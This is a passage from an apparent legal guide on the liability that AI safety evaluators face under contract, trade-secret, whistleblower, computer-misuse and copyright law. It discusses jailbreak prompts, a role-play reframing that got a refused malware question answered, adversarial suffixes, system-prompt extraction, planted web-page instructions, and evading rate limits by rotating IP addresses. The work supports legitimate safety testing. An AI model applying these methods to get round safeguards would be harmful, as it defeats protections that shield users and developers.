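| AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Interviews and extensive internal data | Redact any non-public information | That Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence |

The last arrangement gave METR the most access and, with no developer veto, more control over its conclusions. It also led to the heaviest redactions, since an evaluator that sees more confidential information gives the developer more to remove.

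### Trade secrets and orders against publication

A developer that sues an evaluator for breach of contract can also bring a trade-secret claim. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret and that has economic value because others do not know it. Someone who learns a secret under a duty of confidentiality and discloses it without consent may have to pay for the owner's losses. If the disclosure was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount.

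Training methods and model weights would easily qualify as trade secrets. A failure rate is a harder case, because a competitor gains little from knowing that a chatbot gave 78 harmful answers, and avoiding embarrassment is not the kind of economic value the Act protects. The developer would have a better argument if the report explained how the chatbot's internal filters worked. An outside tester who finds the same flaw by sending prompts is safer, since the Act does not treat reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret.

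The developer may also ask a court to stop publication. A review clause makes this easier because it lets the developer see the report before it is published. American judges are very reluctant to ban speech in advance, but they may be less reluctant when the speaker has promised secrecy. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Lane* (1999), a federal judge refused to stop a website operator from publishing Ford's internal documents, even though the operator had probably violated trade-secret law. One reason was that the operator had no confidentiality agreement with Ford.

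The California Supreme Court was more open to orders banning the publication of trade secrets in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), a dispute over code for unlocking DVDs. It held that the First Amendment does not automatically prevent such orders, and stressed that the code was technical and contributed little to public debate. An evaluator could argue that a chatbot's safety failures are a matter of public concern, but this argument would be weaker for publishing the design of a filter than for publishing the failure rate.

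### Reporting to the government

An evaluator that cannot publish a finding may still be able to report it. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), an individual is not liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers documents filed in court under seal. It is not limited to the developer's employees, so an evaluator's staff can rely on it.

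The immunity does not cover publication, and a dangerous model might not violate any law. The section also does not mention breach of contract, although courts often refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who reports wrongdoing to the authorities. The official must also work for a federal, state or local government in the United States. METR therefore could not rely on the section to send Byrne's committee the unredacted report.

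The immunity may not end a lawsuit quickly either. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an employee who had given company files to a lawyer asked a federal judge in Massachusetts to dismiss the trade-secret claim. The judge refused because the immunity depended on facts that nobody had yet established, such as what the files contained.

Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to use a confidentiality agreement to stop an individual from reporting possible securities violations to the commission. The rule could help an evaluator who finds that a developer has misled investors about safety.

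### Whistleblower laws and outside evaluators

California's SB 53, the state's 2025 law on advanced AI, protects staff who report catastrophic risks or violations of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It also bars developers from using contracts to prevent such reports. But it protects only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. METR's staff do that kind of work at Anthropic, but they are not Anthropic's employees. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have also protected contractors and unpaid advisers.

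New York's general whistleblower law covers some individual contractors as well as employees, but an evaluator's independence may still put it outside the law. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the group accepts no compensation for its risk assessments and evaluations, which makes its staff look even less like contractors working for the developer. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced in May 2025, would also have covered independent contractors.

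European law protects more people than California's SB 53. The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers self-employed people, volunteers and anyone working under a company's contractors or suppliers, if they report breaches they learned about through work. The AI Act extends this protection to reports of breaches of the Act. An evaluator's employee would have a reasonable argument for protection in Europe, but not under SB 53.

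### If the 39% figure came from inside

Suppose the developer had given the invented nonprofit an early version of the chatbot under a confidentiality agreement, and the 78 harmful answers came from that version. The developer would have authorised the jailbreak prompts, so they would no longer be a problem. But publishing the figure without permission would probably breach the agreement, even if the nonprofit had counted carefully.

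The company would also have a stronger claim for the loss of the $600,000 hospital contract. Unlike a company suing an ordinary subscriber, it could say that it made the evaluator promise to keep test results secret to prevent this kind of loss. The nonprofit's First Amendment argument from *Food Lion* would be weaker, because the nonprofit, like the newspapers in *Cohen*, would have broken a promise of secrecy.

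Inside access might give the nonprofit the evidence it lacks for saying that the company "misled the public". If the nonprofit found an internal test from before the advertising campaign in which the safeguards blocked only 60% of the same kind of requests, it could show that the company had reason to doubt its 95% claim. The test would greatly help the nonprofit defend against a defamation suit, but the agreement would probably forbid publishing it. The nonprofit's staff could instead take the document to a lawyer or report suspected deceptive advertising to the Federal Trade Commission in confidence, relying on section 1833(b).

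The nonprofit could publish a failure rate by waiting for the chatbot's release and running a new test from an ordinary account. Its agreement would have to allow independent work, and ideally the testers would never have seen the internal material. METR (2026) limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames. The nonprofit has only three staff, so before anyone signs the agreement, it should decide who will not see the internal material.

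## Computer-misuse law

A developer can also accuse an evaluator of hacking. The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes unauthorised access to a computer both a crime and grounds for a civil suit. Someone who tests a chatbot through a valid account probably does not violate the CFAA, even if the tests break the terms of service, though courts have not settled this for AI models. The risk is much higher for someone who returns after a ban or accesses other users' data.

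### What the CFAA prohibits

The CFAA's main provision applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or "exceeds authorized access", and thereby obtains information. The first phrase covers outsiders, such as someone who logs in with a stolen password. The second covers people who have some access but go beyond it, such as a customer who opens files reserved for staff. The provision applies to practically any computer connected to the internet, and reading information counts as obtaining it.

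Good intentions are not a defence under the CFAA, which has no exemption for research, as *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) points out. The most detailed analysis of AI testing under the law is *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Kumar, 2024), which explains that someone who deliberately gets past a login acts "intentionally" even if they only want to find and report a flaw.

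Other provisions of the CFAA cover damage, such as harm from a computer virus. Courts have generally held that revealing confidential information is not damage, but that disrupting a system is. In *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), a federal appeals court let a homebuilder sue a union whose supporters had flooded the company's phone and email systems.

To bring a civil suit, a company usually has to show a loss of at least $5,000 within one year. The loss can include staff time spent investigating the access, the cost of restoring a system and revenue lost while a service was down. It does not include revenue lost because customers left after reading a negative report, which is one reason X's computer-access claim against the Center for Countering Digital Hate failed.

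Some companies easily meet the CFAA's $5,000 loss threshold. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the hours that Facebook's staff spent investigating and responding were enough. In 2024, a Delaware jury found that Booking.com had violated the CFAA in obtaining fares from Ryanair's website, and put the loss at exactly $5,000. But the judge overturned the verdict in January 2025 because Ryanair had not proved $5,000 of qualifying loss.

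If the hypothetical nonprofit's 200 prompts led to an investigation by an engineer who costs $100 an hour, the engineer would have to spend 50 hours on it to reach the statute's $5,000 loss threshold. The developer might try to add the cost of fixing the flaw, an issue that *Shooting the Messenger* (Pfefferkorn, 2022) examines. The nonprofit would have a good answer, because the statute covers the cost of returning a system to its earlier condition, and the chatbot already had the flaw.

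### Van Buren, hiQ and Sandvig

Before 2021, some courts held that a person exceeded authorised access by using a website in a way its terms prohibited. Companies could therefore turn an ordinary contract dispute into a hacking claim. *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) largely ended that practice.

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a police database for a licence plate in exchange for money as part of an FBI sting. He had a valid login, but department policy allowed searches only for police work. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction by six votes to three. It held that a person exceeds authorised access under the CFAA by obtaining information from files, folders or databases that are off limits to them. Someone who may enter an area of a computer does not violate the CFAA by using it for a forbidden purpose.

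The Court did not decide whether only technical barriers, such as passwords, can restrict access under the CFAA, or whether contracts can too. Dilbeck (2021), in *Justices’ CFAA Ruling Shows Contract Safeguards Insufficient*, distinguishes contractual limits on use, which cannot support a CFAA claim, from contractual limits on access, which the Court left open.

A developer can phrase many rules as limits on either use or access. "Users may not use jailbreak prompts" limits use, while "anyone who uses jailbreak prompts loses permission to access the service" is phrased as a limit on access. An evaluator would have a strong argument against accepting the second version as a limit on access, because doing so would let companies avoid *Van Buren* by rewording their terms.

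The analytics company hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit ruled in 2019 that this probably did not violate the CFAA because the pages did not require a login. It reached the same result in 2022, after the Supreme Court asked it to reconsider the case in light of *Van Buren*. An evaluator can rely on the ruling when collecting transcripts or safety reports that anyone can open. But a judge found in November 2022 that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment the next month.

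*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) is closer to AI testing. Academics planned to create fictional accounts on hiring websites to test whether the sites discriminate by race or gender. The sites' terms banned false information, so the researchers, fearing prosecution, sued the government before starting. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that their plan would not violate the CFAA merely because it broke the sites' terms. Other judges do not have to follow a trial court's decision, but *Van Buren* has since made the court's reasoning more persuasive.

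### Five things testers do

The table gives a rough estimate of the risk for an evaluator who has no special permission from the developer.

| Act | CFAA risk | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompting through a valid account | Fairly low | Are the model's safeguards a gate? |
| Automated querying | Low at modest volume | Did the tester evade a technical limit or slow the service? |
| Opening a new account after a ban | Substantial | Did the developer clearly withdraw permission? |
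| Obtaining hidden instructions | Uncertain | Are the instructions a separate area of the system? |
| Reaching other users' data | High | Did the people responsible for the data allow it? |

**Adversarial prompting.** Albert and colleagues think a person who has no permission to use a model clearly violates the law by prompting it this way. They are much less certain about someone with an account, because nobody knows what the separate "areas" of a language model are. Some passages in *Van Buren* suggest that a violation requires entering an area. On that reading, a tester who only types into the prompt box has not entered one, much like a thief who tricks someone behind a closed door into revealing a secret. Other passages refer to obtaining information that is off limits, and a court might decide that a safety filter puts certain answers off limits.

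Albert and colleagues conclude that a developer has a reasonable but uncertain case. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) reads *Van Buren* more narrowly and argues that misusing a service you may lawfully access does not violate the CFAA. The narrower reading seems better for most safety tests. When the hypothetical chatbot gave 78 harmful answers, it generated new text for an authorized customer and did not retrieve the answers from a folder closed to customers. The developer would have a better argument if the chatbot had reproduced private records from its training data.

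**Automated querying.** Sending prompts by script through a consumer account may breach the contract, but after *Van Buren* the breach alone should not be enough for a CFAA claim. The risk rises if the evaluator gets around a technical limit, for example by defeating a test meant to block bots or by spreading requests over many accounts to avoid a cap. Heavy traffic can also cause damage in the CFAA's sense if it slows the service for others, as in *Pulte Homes*. An evaluator should stay within the published rate limits and keep records showing it did.

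**A new account after a ban.** Power Ventures ran a website that let people manage several social networks in one place, and its users gave it permission to enter their Facebook accounts. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's IP address, but Power switched addresses and continued. The Ninth Circuit held that Power's access after the letter was unauthorised. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the case established that a platform can withdraw a third party's permission even when users voluntarily shared their passwords.

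The artist Reid Southen opened another Midjourney account after the company banned him. He could have argued that the sign-up page was open to everyone and gave him a valid new login. That argument is weaker if a company has written to a named person or organisation to withdraw all permission. It is safer for a banned evaluator to stop testing and ask for access in writing. Using a colleague's account is unlikely to help if the ban covers the whole organisation.

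**Hidden instructions.** Developers usually add instructions, called a system prompt, to each user's request before the model processes it, and they often keep these instructions secret. Under the first reading of *Van Buren*, a tester who gets the model to reveal them has used only the prompt box, which the tester was allowed to use. Under the second, the instructions could be off-limits information. Disclosure alone is unlikely to count as damage. The law is less certain here than for harmful answers because the developer wrote this text in advance and deliberately withheld it. A model can also make up instructions, so an evaluator should describe the result as text that the model presented as its system prompt.

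**Other users' data.** Opening other users' data is the clearest violation of the five. Another customer's conversations are in a separate account with its own login, so a tester who opens them has entered an off-limits area, even if the tester's own account is valid. A missing password is a poor defence. In 2010 two men discovered that AT&T's website would give out an iPad owner's email address to anyone who supplied the device's ID number, and they collected about 114,000 addresses. One of them, Andrew Auernheimer, was sentenced to 41 months in prison. An appeals court threw out his conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state, so the court did not decide whether he had violated the CFAA.

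The safest way to test for this flaw is for evaluators to use two of their own accounts, if the terms allow it, and check whether one can reach the other's data. If a stranger's data appears, they should stop, copy no more than is needed to describe the problem, and tell the developer.

The same precaution applies to tests of whether an AI assistant obeys instructions planted in a web page or email. The evaluator should build its own page and send only its own assistant there. Albert and colleagues think the person who planted the instructions is less likely to be liable when an unsuspecting user's assistant does the accessing, but the test could still harm that user.

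### Claims over publishing a method

A developer might also argue that publishing the prompts is itself a violation, because readers could use them to damage the model. The Boston transit authority made a similar argument in 2008, when three MIT students planned a conference talk about flaws in its fare cards. It claimed that giving the talk would amount to transmitting information that damages a computer. A judge issued a temporary order stopping the talk. Ten days later another judge refused to extend the order and doubted that the CFAA applied to speaking to an audience, but by then the students had missed the conference.

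Albert and colleagues argue that a damage claim over a prompt in plain English would also face a serious First Amendment objection. They acknowledge that a court might give a prompt less protection by treating it as functional, like computer code. Either way, an evaluator with a deadline should have a lawyer ready before announcing a talk about a serious flaw.

### OpenAI's accusation against The New York Times

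In February 2024 OpenAI asked a federal court in New York to dismiss much of *The New York Times*'s copyright suit against it. The suit included examples of ChatGPT reproducing Times articles almost word for word. OpenAI said the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT with "deceptive prompts" that broke its terms. The Times's lawyer replied that the newspaper had simply used the product to look for evidence of copying.

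In its motion to dismiss, OpenAI accused The New York Times of hacking its products. OpenAI used the accusation to attack the newspaper's evidence and did not bring a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). In spring 2025, Judge Sidney Stein let the main copyright claims continue without deciding whether the newspaper's prompts were hacking. The accusation therefore set no precedent, but other developers may accuse evaluators of hacking in demand letters. The evaluator's lawyer should then ask which login or technical barrier the evaluator allegedly bypassed.

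### Amazon v. Perplexity

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Perplexity's Comet browser has an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction that temporarily barred the assistant from its store.

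The Ninth Circuit lifted the order, holding that Perplexity was probably not itself accessing Amazon's computers, because the assistant was "a tool, not a person" and the user had set it to work. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, reports that the judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to prosecution. A claim under California's computer-crime law failed for the same reason, though that law is broader than the CFAA in some ways and has no $5,000 minimum.

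On August 18, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (Yona, 2026). On September 10, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block the assistant (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case then continued in the lower court.

The ruling helps companies that sell automated testing software more than evaluators who run it. If a client runs a red-teaming agent from its own computer, the seller can argue that the client accessed the system. An evaluator who runs the agent can't shift responsibility to the software. Evaluators who send a shopping assistant to real stores may need permission from the stores as well as the assistant's developer. They could avoid needing the stores' permission by building a mock store.

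The judges kept the ruling narrow. They distinguished *Power Ventures* without overruling it and noted that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says that contract and tort claims remain available and that a court might treat a more autonomous agent differently.

### The Justice Department's policy on good-faith research

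The Department of Justice announced in May 2022 that federal prosecutors should not bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability", and must try to avoid harming people. The researcher must also use the findings primarily to make that type of product or service safer or to protect its users.

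A tester who checks whether a chatbot leaks private messages fits this definition well, but one who checks whether it gives women worse career advice may not, because bias is not obviously a security flaw. Nor is harmful medical advice. HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, asked the department to explain how the policy applies to AI. Its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026).

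The policy may still help bias researchers because prosecutors will also decline most cases that rest only on a breach of contractual limits, as Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022) explains. The department's examples include creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites, as the researchers in *Sandvig* wanted to do. But prosecutors may treat access as unauthorised once someone has received and understood a clear cease-and-desist letter.

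The department does not consider research good-faith if its purpose is extortion, according to the National Law Review. A testing firm should therefore never offer to keep a flaw quiet if the developer buys its services.

CyberScoop still treated the Justice Department's charging policy as current in 2026. The department can change it without asking Congress, so an evaluator planning risky work should check the latest version in the Justice Manual, the department's handbook for prosecutors. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* stresses that the policy has no effect on civil claims, so a developer can still sue. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors either.

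### The UK's Computer Misuse Act

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to use a computer to knowingly gain unauthorised access to programs or data. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Prosecutors do not need to prove that the access caused any loss or that the person obtained anything. A more serious offence covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a computer or is reckless about impairing one.

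The UK's Computer Misuse Act has no defence for research. Access is unauthorised if the person has no right to control it and no consent from someone who does. A valid account is good evidence of consent, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in 1999 that permission to see some data does not extend to other data of the same kind. British courts have said little about whether breaking a website's terms cancels consent, so testers in Britain have less guidance than Americans have from *Van Buren*.

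The security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a legal defence for researchers in December 2025, as Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* (2025) reported. The government announced in May 2026 that it would change the law through its National Security Bill. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* (2026) cited people briefed on the plan, who said the defence would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, before confirming that it was real. They would also have to be British nationals with an accreditation that only about 300 people held.

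That version would barely help AI evaluators. Asking a chatbot questions is not scanning in the usual sense, and a single harmful answer is weak evidence of how often a model fails. The plan would also require accredited researchers to run tests personally, and it did not address tests run by AI agents. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal. One researcher told The Record that a senior police officer had advised them not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Insurers probably won't accept that assurance, though evaluators may find it reassuring.

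### Outputs that are illegal to create

A developer's consent usually defeats a computer-misuse claim because it makes the access authorised, but it does not make illegal material legal. The most important example is child sexual abuse images. US federal law covers computer-generated images that look like a photograph of a real child, and a separate statute covers obscene drawings and other images of child abuse. UK law prohibits making indecent "pseudo-photographs" of children. Even a signed agreement from the developer does not permit an evaluator to try to produce such images to test a safeguard.

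Under this rule, even developers cannot lawfully test whether their models can produce the material. In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise selected AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to run such tests under strict conditions. The proposal also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. It would not protect an evaluator who had no authorisation.

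Researchers can study part of the problem without creating or viewing any images. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory checked LAION-5B, a large collection of links to images used to train image generators, by comparing digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse material. A Canadian child-protection centre confirmed the matches. The study found more than 1,000 illegal images.

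If a model produces such an image unexpectedly, the evaluator should immediately stop the test and call a lawyer. US law gives a limited defence to someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, without showing them to anyone else. The usual advice to save every output is dangerous here. The evaluator can keep a written note of the date, model and settings, but should not store the image or send it to the developer as proof.

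Keeping a model's written answers can also be illegal. Under the UK's Terrorism Act 2000, it is an offence to possess information likely to be useful to someone preparing an act of terrorism, unless the possessor has a reasonable excuse. Academic research and journalism can qualify. A British evaluator who stores a model's bomb-making instructions should record why the test needs them and restrict who can open the files. The evaluator should delete the files once the work no longer needs them, unless a lawyer says to preserve them for a dispute.

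## Copyright law's ban on bypassing access controls

Section 1201 of US copyright law makes it illegal to break a digital lock on a copyrighted work. A developer could argue that a chatbot's safeguards are such a lock and that a jailbreak prompt breaks it. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office concluded that section 1201 probably does not cover the usual ways of testing a hosted chatbot. In the same decision, it denied researchers' request for a formal exemption.

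### How section 1201 works

Congress passed section 1201 in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, because digital technology had made it easy to copy films, music and software perfectly. It forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A measure does this if, in its ordinary operation, it requires people to apply information (such as a password), a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. Circumvention includes decrypting the work, or avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure, without the owner's authority.

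The ban is separate from the rules on copying. A film critic who breaks the encryption on a DVD to quote a short clip may violate section 1201 even if the clip is fair use.

Damages are a particular worry for evaluators because a company that wins under section 1201, unlike one suing under the CFAA, can choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proving how much it lost. If a court treated each prompt behind the hypothetical nonprofit's 78 harmful answers as a separate act, the award would be between $15,600 and $195,000. The court could reduce it if the nonprofit proved it had no reason to think it was breaking the law.

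Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain kinds of work from the ban for the next three years. Supporters of an exemption have to show that the ban is interfering with lawful uses or probably will. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, gathers evidence and recommends which exemptions to grant. She must consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department. The first round, in 2000, led to only two exemptions. In 2024, the Register recommended more than two dozen, for purposes such as repairing farm vehicles and unlocking phones.

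Section 1201 also bans supplying circumvention tools. The Librarian cannot exempt anyone from that ban, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021). Even a successful petition might therefore not have protected a researcher who released a jailbreaking program.

### The 2024 request for an exemption

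The request began with a petition from Jonathan Weiss, who wanted researchers to be able to bypass access controls on generative AI models to study bias. HackerOne and two policy groups, the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy, supported it and asked that the exemption also cover "trustworthiness" research, which would include tests for sexual imagery, copyright infringement and other harmful output. Weiss agreed, as did a group of academics that included several people who helped write the safe harbor proposal by Longpre and colleagues.

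An exemption for good-faith security research already existed, but its supporters feared it would not cover testing whether a model discriminates by race. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner both wrote to the Copyright Office about the value of research into AI safety and trustworthiness.

Three groups opposed the petition, and none of them was an AI developer. The organisations that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs feared that the exemption would extend to disc players with AI features. ACT | The App Association, a trade group, said the exemption could damage "all software markets". A coalition called Joint Creators II argued that the petition's supporters had not identified any particular access control, and that user agreements were the real obstacle.

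In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register, Shira Perlmutter, largely agreed with that last objection. She limited her analysis to generative AI systems that run on a company's servers, such as ChatGPT and Midjourney's image generator, because nearly all the evidence was about those. She considered the research valuable and probably fair use. But she recommended refusing the exemption because its supporters had not shown that section 1201 was what hindered the research, and the Librarian refused it. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported that the Office's general counsel, Suzy Wilson, said the decision was not a judgement on the research and that the matter "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

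An exemption might have changed little, as one study in the record shows. Gelei Deng and colleagues tested jailbreak prompts on several chatbots but left Baidu's Ernie out of their main experiment because repeated failed attempts got their accounts suspended. An exemption would not have prevented Baidu from suspending the accounts.

### Accounts and rate limits

The Register accepted that a login is an access control, so someone who hacks into an AI company's systems could violate section 1201. But the researchers described opening a new account after a ban, borrowing a colleague's account, and using their own in ways the terms prohibit. In each case the tester enters a valid password, and the login system works as designed. Most federal trial courts that have considered the question have held that using a valid password without permission is not circumvention.

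Perlmutter added that she was not approving of this conduct, which can still lead to a contract or CFAA claim.

Rate limits restrict how many requests a customer can send in a given time. The Register found that they do not control access in the sense of section 1201, because users comply by holding back, not by entering anything. One of the two ways the supporters had mentioned of dealing with rate limits is a script that waits longer after each error message before trying again. She thought this was closer to obeying the limit than evading it, and noted that OpenAI's own documentation includes instructions and sample code for it.

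The other way is to keep changing the IP address the requests come from. Perlmutter had little evidence on this method, but it did not appear to be circumvention either. She cited a 2016 ruling in *CouponCabin v. Savings.com*, in which a website had blocked all traffic from certain internet and cloud providers. The court rejected the section 1201 claim because the defendants could still reach the site through other providers.

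### Filters, system prompts and alignment training

The Register divided a chatbot's safeguards into three types. Filters are separate programs that check the user's prompt before the model receives it, or the model's answer before the user sees it. Some look for banned words, while others use a second language model to check whether the request breaks the rules. System prompts are the developer's hidden instructions to the model. Alignment training adjusts the model's parameters to make harmful answers less likely.

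Perlmutter found that none of these safeguards effectively controls access to a work. Users do not need a key or a code to get past them, and an almost endless variety of prompts will get through. Even when nobody is trying to bypass them, the safeguards miss some content they should block. In one study she cited, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content.

She also found that jailbreak prompts, as described in the record, were unlikely to count as circumvention even if the safeguards were access controls. In one example, a chatbot refused to answer a question about malware but answered when the researchers hid the question inside a role-play. As far as the record showed, the system had processed the second prompt like any other, with the filters still running and the model unchanged. The researchers had defeated the purpose of the safeguard, and any penalty would come from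 the company's terms of service.

The technique in the record closest to traditional hacking was the adversarial suffix, a string of seemingly random text that makes a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Perlmutter thought that even this might not bypass the model's training any more than a cleverly worded question does.

Fine-tuning, or training a model further on new data, is a harder case because it does change the parameters. But researchers had found that harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. This was one reason she doubted that alignment training was an effective access control.

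Her argument is stronger for alignment training than for filters. A developer could reply that a filter does apply a "process" to every prompt before the user gets an answer, but the developer would still have to identify the copyrighted work that the filter protects. The answer may have no copyright, because the model generated it. It is unsettled whether copyright covers the model, and the user of a hosted chatbot may never gain access to the model anyway, because other programs relay the messages. The Register noted the problem with the model but did not need to resolve it.

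### The disagreement over hidden system prompts

NTIA's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024) supported an exemption for trustworthiness research. According to the Register's account, NTIA agreed with her that creating new accounts and the described ways of getting around rate limits fell outside section 1201. It disagreed about one use of jailbreak prompts, arguing that a tester circumvents a technological measure by using one to extract a system prompt that the developer has trained the model not to reveal.

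NTIA's argument has some force because it identifies a work, the system prompt, which existed before the tester arrived and could well be under copyright if a person wrote it. The argument is weaker on whether there is an access control, since training a model not to reveal the prompt does not create anything that a user is supposed to unlock with a password or other key. Perlmutter replied only briefly, by referring back to her comments on jailbreak prompts in general.

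Extracting a system prompt is therefore riskier for an evaluator than getting a harmful answer. Publishing the whole prompt could also lead to an ordinary copyright infringement claim. Quoting only the lines that support the finding would reduce that risk, but it would not address NTIA's point about how the evaluator obtained them.

The two agencies also disagreed about whether AI researchers should need companies' permission. The security research exemption applies to devices that the researcher has lawfully acquired, or to systems whose owner or operator has authorised the work. NTIA wanted to drop this condition for AI research because the researchers mostly lacked the companies' permission. Perlmutter had serious reservations about an exemption meant mainly for use on other people's servers. She worried that the cost of answering large numbers of prompts could affect companies' ability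 to offer free or cheap services.

As a fallback, NTIA proposed reading the existing security exemption as covering at least some trustworthiness research. On that reading, a model's tendency to discriminate might count as a "security flaw or vulnerability". The Register declined, partly because nobody had asked to change that exemption during the rulemaking. She also pointed out that it would probably not help researchers who lacked the companies' permission.

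### Why the refusal partly helped researchers

NTIA had also asked the Office to say plainly if it thought the researchers' methods fell outside section 1201. The Register did so, and an evaluator who receives a demand letter can now quote her findings on each method.

An exemption could have left some testers worse off. Perlmutter warned that granting one without better evidence could imply that "non-exempted uses violate section 1201 when they likely do not". If the Librarian had exempted only good-faith trustworthiness research, a developer could have argued that an artist checking an image generator for copies of their work needed an exemption and lacked one. Exemptions also expire after three years unless someone applies to renew them, and a lapse would have raised the same doubt about all testers.

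The refusal still left researchers without the certainty they had asked for. Supporters of the exemption had told the Copyright Office that fear of section 1201 was discouraging research, but the Register of Copyrights rejected that claim for lack of specific examples. Her opinion that a lawsuit would probably fail is less reassuring to a small nonprofit than a regulation that rules one out.

### How far an evaluator can rely on the decision

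Register Perlmutter's recommendation explains why the Office refused an exemption, but it does not bind a judge in a later lawsuit. A court might find her reading of the statute persuasive, but it could also side with NTIA on system prompts, or hear evidence about a safeguard that works differently. She repeatedly limited her conclusions to the record before her, which she called thin in places. Her findings might also help an evaluator that lost show that it had no reason to think it was breaking the law.

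The decision covers only section 1201, not contract claims or the CFAA.

It also leaves out models that run on the user's own device. For example, an evaluator might decrypt a small model stored in a phone app to test it offline. The statute names decryption as a form of circumvention, so the Register's statements about prompts would be little help. The security research exemption might protect an evaluator who owns the phone and is looking for a security flaw. It is much less clear that it would protect one who is testing the model for bias. Openly published weights are a simpler case, because a developer that lets people download the files usually hasn't put access controls on them.

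### The 2027 rulemaking

The Register encouraged AI researchers to take part in the next cycle if they could show that section 1201 was hindering their work. That cycle began in June 2026, and petitions were due on August 24. The Office published its proposals on October 28, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The Office plans to renew every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which will get a full review because opponents raised substantial objections. The renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

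Gayed (2026) reports in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* that the Copyright Office intends to renew the exemption for good-faith security research in its current form. An evaluator looking for security flaws in a model on their own device could therefore keep relying on it. The Office also confirmed that an exemption for academic text and data mining lets eligible researchers break digital locks to compile training data for AI models. That exemption covers building datasets, so it does not help someone testing a company's chatbot.

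The Office sorted the requests for new or broader exemptions, together with the disputed medical one, into ten classes. Gayed's partial list includes captioning, disc playback, smart TVs, video games and repair. Van der Sar's *Funimation Shutdown Fuels Push for DMCA Exemption to Legally Rip Anime Content* describes a group of petitions about making personal copies of films and series. Neither account mentions a class for AI research, but neither lists all ten, so an evaluator would need to check the October 28 notice to rule one out.

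Supporters of an exemption must file their comments and evidence by December 7, 2026. Opponents have until February 22, 2027, and replies are due on March 22, with public hearings in the spring. If one of the classes covers AI testing, the 2024 refusal suggests that its supporters will need to name a specific lock, explain how a researcher would get past it, and describe a project that section 1201 stopped. If none does, researchers will probably have to wait until 2029 to petition again, unless Congress acts first.

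## Safe harbors for good-faith AI evaluation

A legal safe harbor is an AI developer's promise not to sue over research that meets stated conditions, and a technical safe harbor is a promise not to suspend or restrict the accounts used for that research. The safe harbors that large developers have published mostly protect people who look for security flaws. They give much less protection to people who test how a chatbot answers harmful requests, and hardly any mention lawsuits over the resulting report.

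### From security research to the March 2024 letter

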